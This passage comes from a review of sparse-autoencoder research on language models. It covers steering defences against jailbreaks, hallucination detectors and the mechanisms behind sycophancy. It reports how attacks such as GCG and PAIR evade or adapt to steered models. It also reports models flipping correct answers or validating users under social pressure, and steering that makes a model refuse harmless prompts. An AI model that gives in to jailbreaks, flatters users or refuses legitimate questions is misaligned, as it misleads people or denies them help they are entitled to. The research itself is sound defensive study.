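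Using more latents isn't enough either. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped their two best latents together, the model refused 90.26% of harmless WildGuard prompts and its MMLU score fell to 25.97%. How the latents are chosen probably matters more than how many are used. A latent chosen because it fires during one refusal may affect many things besides refusal, whereas CC-Delta selects only latents that change consistently across hundreds of requests.

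The choice of layer may have contributed too. O'Brien and colleagues chose an early layer because its SAE had a low training loss, but Assogba and colleagues compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs and found no consistent link between reconstruction quality and steering results.

Part of the difference is that the two groups emphasised different results. Both studied Llama 3.1 8B, and their results look similar at low steering strengths. With a clamp of 1.5, O'Brien and colleagues raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13 points and lost about 2 points on MMLU. CC-Delta raised its safety score by about 6.5 points and lost less than 1 point on MMLU and about 7 points on IFEval, which O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure. The safety measures and test prompts differ, so finding out which method is better would require running both on the same model, prompts and benchmarks.

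We also learn little from CC-Delta's success about why jailbreaks work. Only six of its top 25 latents in Llama fired in the jailbroken prompts, and the labels for the 25 include health-conscious drinks, cloud-computing permissions and Java classes.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attack designed for an undefended model may fail against a steered one simply because the model has changed. O'Brien and colleagues tested Phi-3 Mini against GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find a string of text that makes it comply. Clamping two refusal latents to only 4 cut the attack's success rate from 53.75% to 13.00% and lowered the MMLU score by about 3 points. But they had optimised the strings with steering switched off, so the attack was not adapted to the steered model.

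PAIR, which adapts to the target's answers, was much harder to stop. Clamping the main latent to 4 reduced PAIR's success rate only from 91.44% to 86.88%. Reducing it to 10.01% required a clamp of 12, the setting that ruined the benchmark scores.

CC-Delta was tested against 13 attacks, none of which used the steered model's gradients to optimise a prompt. An attacker with a copy of the model and the vector could do this, and such an attack would be a good test of whether the fixed vector blocks jailbreaks or only forces attackers to find different wording. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, so it is also unknown how well the method works on much larger models.

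Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this kind of test on a different defence. They replaced an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the reconstruction error, and didn't steer any latent. This edit depends on the activation, so it can't reduce to a fixed vector. They optimised GCG's strings through the SAE. Across six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the median attack success rate was 19.05%, compared with 55.0% for attacks optimised and run without the SAE.

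Discarding the error also removes information that the model may need, and the effect on ordinary performance depended on the layer. The attacks were limited to 500 optimisation steps, so an attacker who ran more steps might succeed more often.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering a model for a harmless purpose can make jailbreaks easier, partly because it makes the model's activations on harmful requests look more like those on harmless ones. Operators should therefore repeat their jailbreak tests even when they steer for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks.

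## Tracing and reducing hallucinations

Like a jailbroken model, a model that invents a birthday for an obscure chess player has answered a question it should have declined. An engineer could therefore try a similar remedy and strengthen whatever makes the model say it doesn't know. The risk is also similar, because a model can avoid hallucinating by declining every question, including those it could answer correctly.

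Other hallucinations, such as misquoting a document or confusing two inventors the model has learned a lot about, need a remedy that gives the user the right answer rather than no answer.

| Kind of hallucination | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts about something unfamiliar | giving a birthplace for a made-up basketball player | decline |
| Contradicting or going beyond a supplied document | giving a person's age when the article doesn't mention it | keep to the document |
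| Slips in numbers or names | confusing Tesla with Edison | recall the right answer |
| Failing to recall facts after further training | naming the wrong country for a place it used to get right | recall the right answer |

These failures may have little in common inside the model. For example, a latent that fires on unfamiliar names would probably stay inactive while the model misreports an article about Michael Jordan.

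### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues studied hallucinations about unfamiliar things. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They used the first Gemma Scope SAEs to look for latents that fired only on names the model could give correct facts about, or only on names it couldn't.

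The best latents worked across all four categories. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the known-entity latent fired on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent fired on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Because familiar names are easier to predict, Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these latents only track how likely each token was. In a large sample of web text, they found almost no correlation between the latents' activity and the token's probability, although the unknown-entity latents tended to fire on less predictable tokens.

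They also tried the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of the new songs on which the latent fired | Llama 3.1, 8B | Larger Gemma 2 (9B) | Smaller Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | 76% | 55% | 53% |
| Known-entity latent | 13% | 22% | 6% |

All three models show the expected pattern, but a detector based on the unknown-entity latent would have missed nearly half of the new songs in both Gemma models. Some of these misses may not be errors, because a few of the titles could have appeared in the training data.

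### What steering did to refusals and inventions

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat models at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made the smaller Gemma decline almost every question about unknown entities, and removing its direction made the model decline less often.

Strengthening the known-entity latent had a smaller effect, reducing refusals slightly in the smaller Gemma and not at all in Llama. In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but steering made it invent an answer. Steering affected refusals less overall in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama.

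Stronger steering didn't always make the model more cautious. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to real-time information. At 500, it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player, although the dataset was about basketball players. At 800, it changed the name to "Leo Barnhart" and repeated the claim about soccer. This is only one question, but a strength of 500 is within the range of 400 to 550 that Ferrando and colleagues chose for their main experiments.

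Steering with the unknown-entity latent also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. This is good evidence that the latent affects refusals, but such refusals would make a deployed chatbot less useful. Ferrando and colleagues also found that steering Llama increased its refusals of questions about known entities. They don't report how often steering made the model refuse questions it would have answered correctly, so their results don't show whether steering would help users overall.

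Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly, invents answers to 25 and declines 15. Steering that made it decline every question would eliminate the 25 invented answers but also the 60 correct ones. If steering instead made it decline 20 of the questions it had invented answers to and only 3 of those it had answered correctly, most users would probably accept the trade. A chart of refusals on unknown entities could look good in either case, because it leaves out the correct answers lost.

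An engineer could reduce the side effects of steering by applying it only when the unknown-entity latent is already active, as some jailbreak defences do with latents for harm. But in the smaller Gemma, this would have left steering off for nearly half of the new songs.

### How recognition affects recall

Besides refusals, Ferrando and colleagues studied how the latents affect recall. When Gemma 2 completes a sentence about a known entity, attention in the early layers gathers the name into the name's last token. Later attention heads extract facts from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt. With the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, for example, one head extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams.

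These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent on a known name reduced attention to that name, and strengthening the known-entity latent on an unknown name increased it. Recognition therefore seems to influence whether the model looks up facts, as well as whether it declines to answer. If so, forcing recognition of a made-up name could make these heads retrieve facts about someone else, although the experiments don't trace an invented answer back to this kind of retrieval.

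The experiment used ten random latents as controls, each tested on 100 prompts. The known-entity latent increased attention significantly more than all ten controls in both Gemma models and seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than nine controls in the smaller Gemma and all ten in Llama, but only one in the larger Gemma. That model's second-ranked unknown-entity latent reduced it significantly more than nine controls.

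Asking the model directly was less informative. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made it less inclined to say "yes" about known entities. Their work offers a way to detect unfamiliar names and explains part of how the model handles them. Engineers can also use it to increase or decrease refusals, but it is not yet a tested repair.

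### The default refusal in Claude

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to find a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the bomb jailbreak described earlier. According to the paper, Claude declines to answer by default because latents for being unable to answer are active unless something suppresses them. When the model recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan, latents for known entities suppress this default and the model answers. An unfamiliar name doesn't activate the known-entity latents, so the model declines.

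This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name is familiar enough to activate the known-entity latents. These latents can suppress the refusal, and the model then hallucinates a plausible answer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the "can't answer" latent has a default score of 5 and a threshold of 1, and that recognizing a name lowers the score.

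| Name | Subtracted by recognition | Remaining score | Fact stored? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown person | 0 | 5 | no | declines |
| Very famous person | 6 | −1 | yes | correct answer |
| Fairly well-known person | 4.5 | 0.5 | no | invention |

In this example, the model makes up an answer because the person's name triggers recognition whether or not the model knows the particular fact in question. Making recognition harder to trigger would prevent this, but the model would also decline questions about other fairly well-known people whose details it does know.

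Lindsey and colleagues suspect that this kind of faulty suppression often causes hallucinations. But each attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it can't show what share of Claude's hallucinations arise this way. Their account offers an explanation for invented answers but doesn't provide a way to detect or fix them.

The results from Gemma and Llama only partly fit this explanation. If recognition switches off a default refusal in those models too, strengthening the known-entity latent should make them answer far more often, but it had only a slight effect in the smaller Gemma and none in Llama. A single SAE latent may capture only part of what the model uses to recognise a name. Alternatively, different training may produce different mechanisms, in which case a repair designed for Claude might not work in other models.

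### Latents for uncertainty about an answer

A detector for cases like Karpathy's would need to respond to missing facts as well as unfamiliar names. Ferrando and colleagues searched for latents that do this in chat models by excluding refusals and comparing activations for correct and wrong answers. They took the activations just before each answer began, after the model had processed the whole question.

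In the first-generation Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, the best latent activates on text about things that are unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire, which "remains under investigation", or a man's medical condition, which the police had not disclosed. The latent was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones.

As a detector of wrong answers, this latent had an AUC of 0.73. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The result shows that the model's activations contain some information about whether an answer will be wrong before the model starts to give it, but a chatbot that declined whenever this latent was active would also withhold many correct answers. The test left out basketball players because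 the model declined nearly all questions about them.

### Contradicting a supplied document

Many companies supply a model with documents and ask it to answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model can still contradict the documents or add details they don't contain. Knowing whether the model recognises a name is of limited use for catching these errors, because an answer can be true without being supported by the documents.

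Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector for these failures called RAGLens. They run the document, the question and the finished answer through a model and record each latent's highest value anywhere in the answer. Next, they rank the latents by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a latent's value reduces uncertainty about whether the answer contains a hallucination. The highest-ranked latents go into a model of the form

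risk score = β₀ + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K),

where z₁ is the highest value of the first selected latent, and f₁ is a curve learned from labelled answers. A curve can rise, fall or level off, which a linear probe's fixed weights can't do. Because the contributions add up, a user can see which latents raised the score and which words activated them.

One useful latent in Llama 3.1 8B fired on "at the age of 34" when the document gave no age, and on "released in August" when it gave no release date. GPT-5 labelled this latent as unsupported numbers and times. Another latent, which lowered the risk score, fired on words that matched the document. A latent for numbers in general could produce examples similar to the first, since numbers are easy to get wrong. To address this, Xiong and colleagues changed the documents in case studies and found that the selected latents' activity changed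 in response.

The main comparison was between RAGLens and 20 other detectors, on answers by two Llama 2 models from two datasets with human labels, RAGTruth and Dolly. The strongest competitors by AUC were ReDeEP, which also uses the model's internal activity, and ITI, which uses linear probes.

| Dataset and model | RAGLens AUC | Best other AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.841 | 0.746 (ReDeEP) |
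| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.896 | 0.850 (ITI) |
| Dolly, Llama 2 7B | 0.876 | 0.795 (ReDeEP) |
| Dolly, Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.842 (ReDeEP) |

RAGLens came first in every case, but its lead varied from nearly 10 points on RAGTruth with the smaller model to 1.5 points on Dolly with the larger one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on hallucinated and on faithful answers, was between 76% and 83%.

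In a separate test on a smaller Llama model, the detector worked better with the latents' scores from before the SAE set weak ones to zero. Accuracy on the TofuEval dataset was 69% with these raw scores and 56% with the usual scores, taken after that step. Zeroing weak scores makes latents easy to read, but it evidently also removes some information about hallucinations.

### Using the warnings to revise answers

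Xiong and colleagues also used RAGLens to reduce hallucinations without steering the model. They asked Llama 2 7B to revise 450 of its own answers. One version of the prompt contained only the detector's verdict on the whole answer, while the other also pointed out the suspicious words. Three language models judged the results, and two people checked a sample of 45.

| Judge | Hallucination rate before | After a general warning | After word-level feedback |
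|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| People (45 answers) | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

Word-level feedback worked better according to every judge, which suggests that the latents' locations in the text are useful. But the reductions were only 4 to 6 percentage points when language models judged the answers. The reduction was much larger in the human evaluation, but the counts were small, with hallucinated answers falling from about 32 to 25. The judges disagreed widely about how many of the original answers contained hallucinations, so the reductions are more informative than the rates.

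The comparison didn't include a model that revised its answers without a warning, so some of the improvement might come from the second attempt itself. The hallucination rates also don't show whether the revisions removed correct statements. RAGLens detects unfaithful answers fairly well on these datasets and has reduced them modestly. Its latents help locate errors in the text, but Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether those latents cause the errors.

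### Slips in numbers and names

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied short factual answers in which the model gives the wrong number or name. It used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 1,800 answers based on the HaluEval benchmark. Half of the answers were hallucinations, split equally between wrong numbers and wrong names.

Chen and colleagues begin by choosing layers. At each layer, they average the latents over all correct answers and measure the squared distance from this average to a given answer's latents. They call this distance "geometric potential energy". The gap in this energy between hallucinated and correct answers was close to zero up to layer 22, then grew about 20-fold between layers 23 and 35. They interpret this growth as a phase transition, like a sudden physical change of state.

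The evidence doesn't fully support the physical analogy. Activations tend to become larger in later layers of a language model, and squared distances grow with them, so the gap could widen without any sudden change in how the model processes the answer. The measurement was still useful for choosing layers. With 100 latents from layers 23 to 35, the detector had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for the first 13 layers and 0.88 for the last 13.

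Within the chosen layers, they score each latent by how much it directly favours the wrong token over the right one:

Cᵢ = fᵢ × dᵢ · (u_wrong − u_correct),

where fᵢ is the latent's strength, dᵢ is its direction, and u is the direction that the model uses to score a possible next token. For example, if fᵢ is 4 and the latent's direction adds 0.5 per unit to the wrong token and 0.2 to the right one, then Cᵢ is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The score covers only the direct path to the output and ignores anything that later layers do with the latent. A linear classifier then uses the 100 highest-ranked latents to detect hallucinations.

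The table compares HalluSAE with three of its eight baselines. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. SAPLMA and HaloScope are classifiers trained on ordinary activations. TriviaQA, a second question-answering benchmark, supplied 4,000 answers that were not used in training.

| Detector | AUC on HaluEval | AUC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.929 | 0.804 |
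| HaloScope | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| SAPLMA | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.628 | 0.719 |

HalluSAE had the highest score on both benchmarks, but it led HaloScope by 8.5 points on HaluEval and only 1.5 on TriviaQA. Inconsistencies in the paper are larger than that 1.5-point lead. It reports HalluSAE's AUC on TriviaQA as 0.80 in one place and 0.84 in another, and its accuracy on HaluEval as both 82.8% and 85.6%. The TriviaQA result is therefore best read as a near tie with HaloScope.

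Some of the latents seem to match specific errors. One was most active when the model wrongly gave the year as 1993, and another when it confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. Chen and colleagues highlight four such latents and report that 39 of their 40 strongest examples were hallucinations. The researchers had picked these latents for having hallucinations among their strongest examples, which makes the figure less impressive.

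Chen and colleagues describe the latents as causing hallucinations, but they never ablate or steer one to see whether the answer changes. HalluSAE therefore only shows that the latents can detect errors in numbers and names. A natural next experiment would be to ablate the "1993" latent and check whether the model gives the right year or another wrong one.

### Recovering facts lost in fine-tuning

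Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, did intervene, but on an unusual kind of hallucination. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it worse at recalling facts it does. *MoRFI* reproduced this in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B by fine-tuning each model on seven sets of short questions and answers, in which the share of unknown facts rose from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on other questions fell as that share rose, and fell further with longer training.

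Here, every wrong answer counts as a hallucination. The models were not trained to decline questions and always gave a short answer, so the hallucination rate is 100% minus accuracy. This makes the results easy to measure but hard to compare with those of Ferrando and colleagues, whose models could decline to answer.

Dimakopoulos and colleagues searched the middle layer for latents whose average activity rose or fell steadily across the seven versions of a model. They repeated the search on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and kept only latents that ranked among the most changed every time. This left 160 to 713 candidates for each model and direction of change. They then took the most damaged version, trained only on unknown facts, and steered it with one latent at a time.

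| Model | Accuracy after training on unknown facts | With the best single latent | After training on known facts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 39% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% | 21% |
| Mistral, 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% | 38% |

The table's results come from the same questions used to choose the latents and steering strengths. On held-out questions, the four main latents for each model increased accuracy by an average of 22% in Llama, 10% in Gemma and 31% in Mistral, relative to the unsteered model. Llama's increase was about 4 percentage points. Steering with control latents that showed no trend mostly reduced accuracy.

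Looking for steady trends also worked better than comparing only the two extreme versions of each model. When the researchers steered at a fixed strength with the latents that this comparison ranked highest but the trend-based method rejected, accuracy improved in only 108 of 480 trials.

The model trained on known facts also got between 72% and 87% of the recovered answers right. Dimakopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that the damaged model still stores the facts but has trouble retrieving them. This is reasonable evidence, but many of the recovered answers concerned countries and capitals. For one Llama latent, more than half named the country where something was created, and the original Llama had known most facts of that type very well. Some overlap would therefore be likely even if steering only nudged the model towards plausible countries.

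Two of Llama's best latents appear to represent geographical places, yet accuracy improved when Dimakopoulos and colleagues strengthened one and suppressed the other, so the labels alone don't explain the latents' effects. The edits were also two to four times as large as the average change that fine-tuning had made to the activations, so they didn't simply reverse the damage. The researchers say their results show that the latents can influence recall, but not that they are the mechanism of forgetting.

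This is the clearest case here of steering that reduced hallucinations. The models never declined to answer, so steering withheld no correct answers, and the accuracy figures already account for any correct answers it made wrong. But the best steered Llama still got 76% of the questions wrong. Where developers control the fine-tuning data, leaving out facts unfamiliar to the model would prevent far more errors than steering corrected.

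### Whether the latents transfer

A latent selected on one dataset may respond to something peculiar to that dataset. Xiong and colleagues checked RAGLens for this by training it on one dataset and applying it to the others. The table gives the AUC for Llama 2 7B. The RAGTruth score is slightly higher in this table than in the comparison with other detectors.

| Trained on | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
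|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth transferred well, but the one trained on AggreFact was barely better than guessing on RAGTruth, and slightly worse, at 0.47, with the 13-billion-parameter model. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to variety in the training data, since RAGTruth covers several tasks and each of the other datasets covers only one.

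Detectors also transferred unevenly between tasks within RAGTruth. With the smaller Llama, a detector trained on summaries scored 0.83 on question answering, but one trained on descriptions of structured data scored only 0.54 on summaries. The hallucinations in all these tasks are failures to follow a supplied document, so even hallucinations of the same broad kind may not share the same signals. The scores can't show whether different latents matter in each task or the same latents need different curves.

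Most of the transferred detectors still did better than the model's own judgment. When Xiong and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B to reason step by step about whether an answer was faithful, its AUC on the three datasets was between 0.48 and 0.57. A detector trained on varied data from other tasks may therefore be worth trying when an engineer has no labelled examples of a new task, provided somebody checks a sample of its outputs.

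Each of these tests covers only one kind of hallucination. The same is true of HalluSAE's two benchmarks, which both consist of short factual questions, yet its AUC still fell by 12 points between them. None of the studies reports using latents selected for unfamiliar names to find contradictions of a document, or the reverse.

Language may be another limit, because Ferrando and colleagues tested their latents only in English. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, uses transcoders to extend the work to other languages and finds shared latents for recognised entities in layers 4 to 10. Steering worked in Arabic even where the model's knowledge was wrong. In one case, the model recognised the Eiffel Tower's name but confidently placed the tower in Dubai.

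## Tracing and reducing sycophancy

A sycophantic model often has the right answer available. The chatbot in the Great Wall example answered correctly until the student stated a belief, so making it decline more questions, as one might to reduce invented facts, wouldn't help. It should change its answer only when the user is right. A latent that only makes the model contradict people would help it resist users' mistakes but would also make it reject valid corrections.

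### The praise latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet. It fired on extravagant flattery, such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". When they clamped it to five times its highest observed strength, Claude responded with over-the-top praise to someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

The demonstration showed that a latent found in ordinary text could make a chatbot flatter someone. It did not measure how often Claude flattered people in normal use, whether the latent was active when Claude did, or whether suppressing the latent would have stopped it. Ordinary text also never pushes the latent to five times its maximum. Templeton and colleagues likewise warned that, although clamping a latent for hatred produced racist text, this didn't mean the model would write such text when operating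 normally.

### Four behaviours and their measures

Flattery is only one of the behaviours that researchers call sycophancy, and they test each behaviour differently.

| Behaviour | Typical test | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping a correct answer | the user objects without giving a reason | share of correct answers that become wrong |
| Validating a user's conduct | the user describes a dispute in which other people judged the user to be at fault | how much more often the model validates the user than people do |
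| Giving way in debate | the user keeps disagreeing with a position assigned to the model | how soon and how often the model changes sides |
| Praising people or their work | the model comments on a user or a piece of work | share of answers with exaggerated praise |

A model can become less sycophantic on one measure and more sycophantic on another, so testing only one topic can be misleading. *A Few Bad Neurons* used SAEs to choose a small set of neurons in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and fine-tuned them to reduce sycophancy. Before training, the model preferred the answer that matched the user's views on 90% of philosophy questions and 91% of questions about language processing. Both figures fell to 50%, the rate expected from random choice. But on political questions, the figure rose from 50% to 80%. The model's score for accepting delusional statements also rose, from 2.9 to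 3.3.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

The behaviours could still share one internal cause. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested this for agreement and praise. They used questions the model could answer correctly by itself, such as 18 − 12, and varied whether the user's suggested answer was right. They counted repeating a wrong suggestion as sycophantic agreement and repeating a right one as genuine agreement. They also added praise for the user to some answers. For each behaviour, they computed a direction from the difference in average activations.

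In early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout. The early layers therefore seem to represent agreement in general, and the middle layers seem to also distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one.

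Steering mostly affected the intended behaviour. In the Qwen model, steering with the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 17 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the two side effects averaged 1 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the praise direction changed praise by 39 points and the more affected kind of agreement by 8. The behaviours also remained separable in harder tests, including conversations in which users pressed a false assumption over several turns.

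These results are good evidence against a single sycophancy mechanism, but they are less informative about how to reduce sycophancy. The unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims in the main test, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement upwards. They increased it without changing genuine agreement much, but reducing it might affect genuine agreement more. Their praise examples were also compliments to the user, such as calling a question insightful. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of what users have produced, so a direction for compliments may miss much of it.

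Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, reached a similar conclusion by editing weights. In each of two open models, they set to zero 1,000 weights that supported giving way to a user's false claims. The models then gave way less often, even on new questions and with new wording. But they found no consistent evidence that the same weights supported overly positive feedback on users' work or excessive validation of their views.

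Searching for latents by label is therefore risky. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) searched Neuronpedia for the word "sycophantic" and tracked the 50 latents in each model whose descriptions matched best. Such a set could mix latents for praise, agreement and text about flatterers. It may still be useful for steering, because a direction computed from several kinds of sycophancy at once can shift all of them, as Vennemeyer and colleagues note. This may be why coarser methods, such as persona vectors, have worked. A mixed set would be less useful for explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

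### Latents for being addressed by someone

Researchers can look for what leads to sycophancy rather than for sycophancy itself. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) started from the difference between a base model, which continues text, and a chat model, which replies to somebody. They call the quality of being directed at someone "addressivity", a term from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. Chat training also rewards a model for satisfying the person it replies to, so they suspected that this training links addressivity to sycophancy.

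Researchers built contrast sets for three cues that someone is being addressed, using 2,000 texts from datasets of everyday conversation, trivia questions and practical requests.

| Cue | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Template | text in the model's own chat format | the same text in one of five other formats |
| Context | "Respond to what the user says" | "Continue the following text" |
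| Pronoun | "I think the answer is B" | "My friend thinks the answer is B" |

For the context and pronoun sets, Sun and colleagues used a language model to check the answers and kept only cases in which the cue had worked as intended. They then ranked the latents by the difference in average strength over the answer and, for each cue, selected the latent at each end of the ranking. They did this for the chat and base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but omitted the chat-format test for the base models, which have no chat format of their own.

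The template contrast is the least convincing because some of the alternative formats also present a conversation, including one that describes a chat between a curious human and an AI assistant. A latent that separates the two sides of the contrast may therefore respond to whether the format is familiar rather than whether anyone is being addressed.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the latents were involved in recognising an addressee. They gave the models transcripts of online chats with four participants and asked who the next message was for. Editing the weights so that no layer could write to a latent's direction made most of the models' predictions less accurate. Before the edit, the base and chat models were about equally good at the task, so chat training doesn't seem to create the ability. When the researchers rebuilt the context and pronoun sets with different wording, the same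 latents ranked highest in all four models.

### What steering the latents did

Sun and colleagues measured sycophancy with 2,000 multiple-choice questions, several sets of requests for personal advice, and debates. One of the advice sets, AITA, consists of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all of the selected posts, readers had decided that the poster did. AITA scores are differences from human replies, so a validation score of 0.50 means that the model validated the poster 50 percentage points more often than people did.

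The table shows the results for the chat models with the two context latents. "Up" means adding the direction of the latent that fires when the model is told to reply to someone, and "down" means adding the direction of the latent that fires when it is told to continue a text.

| Measure | Gemma, unsteered | Up | Down | Llama, unsteered | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers flipped | 75.5% | 85.1% | 73.5% | 72.1% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
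| Validation on AITA | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Accepting the poster's framing on AITA | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Turns before first changing sides in debate | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

Every change was in the expected direction. Across all three cues, 58 of 60 comparisons in Gemma and 54 of 60 in Llama were statistically significant and in the expected direction, compared with only 4 of 64 in the base models. Downward steering left scores on two general tests of chat quality almost unchanged or slightly higher, so it had not simply damaged the models.

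The contrast between base and chat models looks stronger than it is, because the researchers used different latents in each and steered the base models more weakly, at strengths between 1 and 7, compared with as high as 70 in Gemma's chat version. In a fairer second experiment, Sun and colleagues took one context latent from each base model and used it to steer both versions. In Gemma, this raised agreement with users' wrong answers by 36 percentage points in the chat version and 3 in the base version. In Llama, it had almost no effect on such agreement in either version. On AITA, it made Llama side with the poster 37 points more often in the chat version and 20 points more often in the base version. The link seems to get stronger with chat training, but it sometimes already exists in the base model.

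They also selected a later-layer latent associated with sycophantic answers and measured how its activity changed when they ablated the addressivity latent. On AITA, its activity fell by 74% in Gemma's chat version and 9% in its base version. On the multiple-choice questions, ablation made the sycophancy latent more active in both versions, which doesn't fit a simple chain in which being addressed leads the model to answer sycophantically.

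### Why a causal latent can be a weak remedy

In Gemma, upward steering raised answer-flipping by almost 10 percentage points, but downward steering lowered it by only 2. That reduction amounts to about one fewer flipped answer per 100 questions. Unsteered Gemma first answers about 72 of the 100 correctly and then changes 54 of those answers when the user objects, compared with 53 under downward steering.

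Part of this asymmetry comes from the experiment. Upward steering used one latent at a strength of 70, and downward steering used another at a strength of 10. The researchers used a small sample to choose each strength, taking the one with the largest effect that didn't lower accuracy by more than 5%. Because the latents differed, downward steering didn't switch off the one that had made Gemma more sycophantic. Ablating that latent and counting flipped answers would have tested more directly how much it normally contributes, but Sun and colleagues report only what ablation did to the sycophancy latent.

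But even a well-designed test could produce the same asymmetry, because a latent can be sufficient for a failure without being necessary. Suppose a model gives in to a user's objection whenever the factors pushing it to do so total more than 4. A firm objection contributes 5 and the latent normally contributes 1, so removing the latent only lowers the total from 6 to 5, and the model still gives in. A mild objection contributes 2, so the total is normally 3 and the model keeps its answer. Forcing the latent up to 3 raises that total to 5, and the model gives in.

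In Llama, downward steering had the larger effect on both answer-flipping and validation, so the asymmetry isn't a general rule. It also halved Llama's validation score, which makes it a promising remedy for validation. But the answer-flipping rate stayed at or above 73% in Gemma and 67% in Llama with each of the three cues.

Gemma's small improvement looks even smaller when compared with the effect of random latents. Sun and colleagues steered with random latents at the same layers and strengths and concluded that they had no comparable effect. This is true of most of the increases. But at the settings used for the downward template and pronoun latents, random latents gave average flip rates of 73% and 72%, about the same as the chosen latents' 73%. These figures are rough because the controls covered only 100 examples per benchmark. The downward context latent did better than its controls,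 which averaged 77%.

### A model trained to talk to John

Chat formats label the person's messages with a role name, usually "user". If models learn to please whoever has that role, their sycophancy might depend on the name. Sun and colleagues tested this by training the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with "John" as the role name instead of "user". They fine-tuned the models on conversations, then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they replaced "John" with five names from different cultures.

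| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Correct answers flipped | Validation on AITA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.0% | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations with John | 59.2% | 0.45 |
| Also trained on preferences, talking to John | 55.3% | 0.49 |
| Also trained on preferences, talking to others | 54% | 0.49 |
| Google's chat version | 75.5% | 0.50 |

The larger model treated the other names much as it treated John, and so did the smaller model. The larger model's later layers paid less attention to "John" than to the unfamiliar names, so it distinguished the names internally, but this didn't show up in how sycophantic it was.

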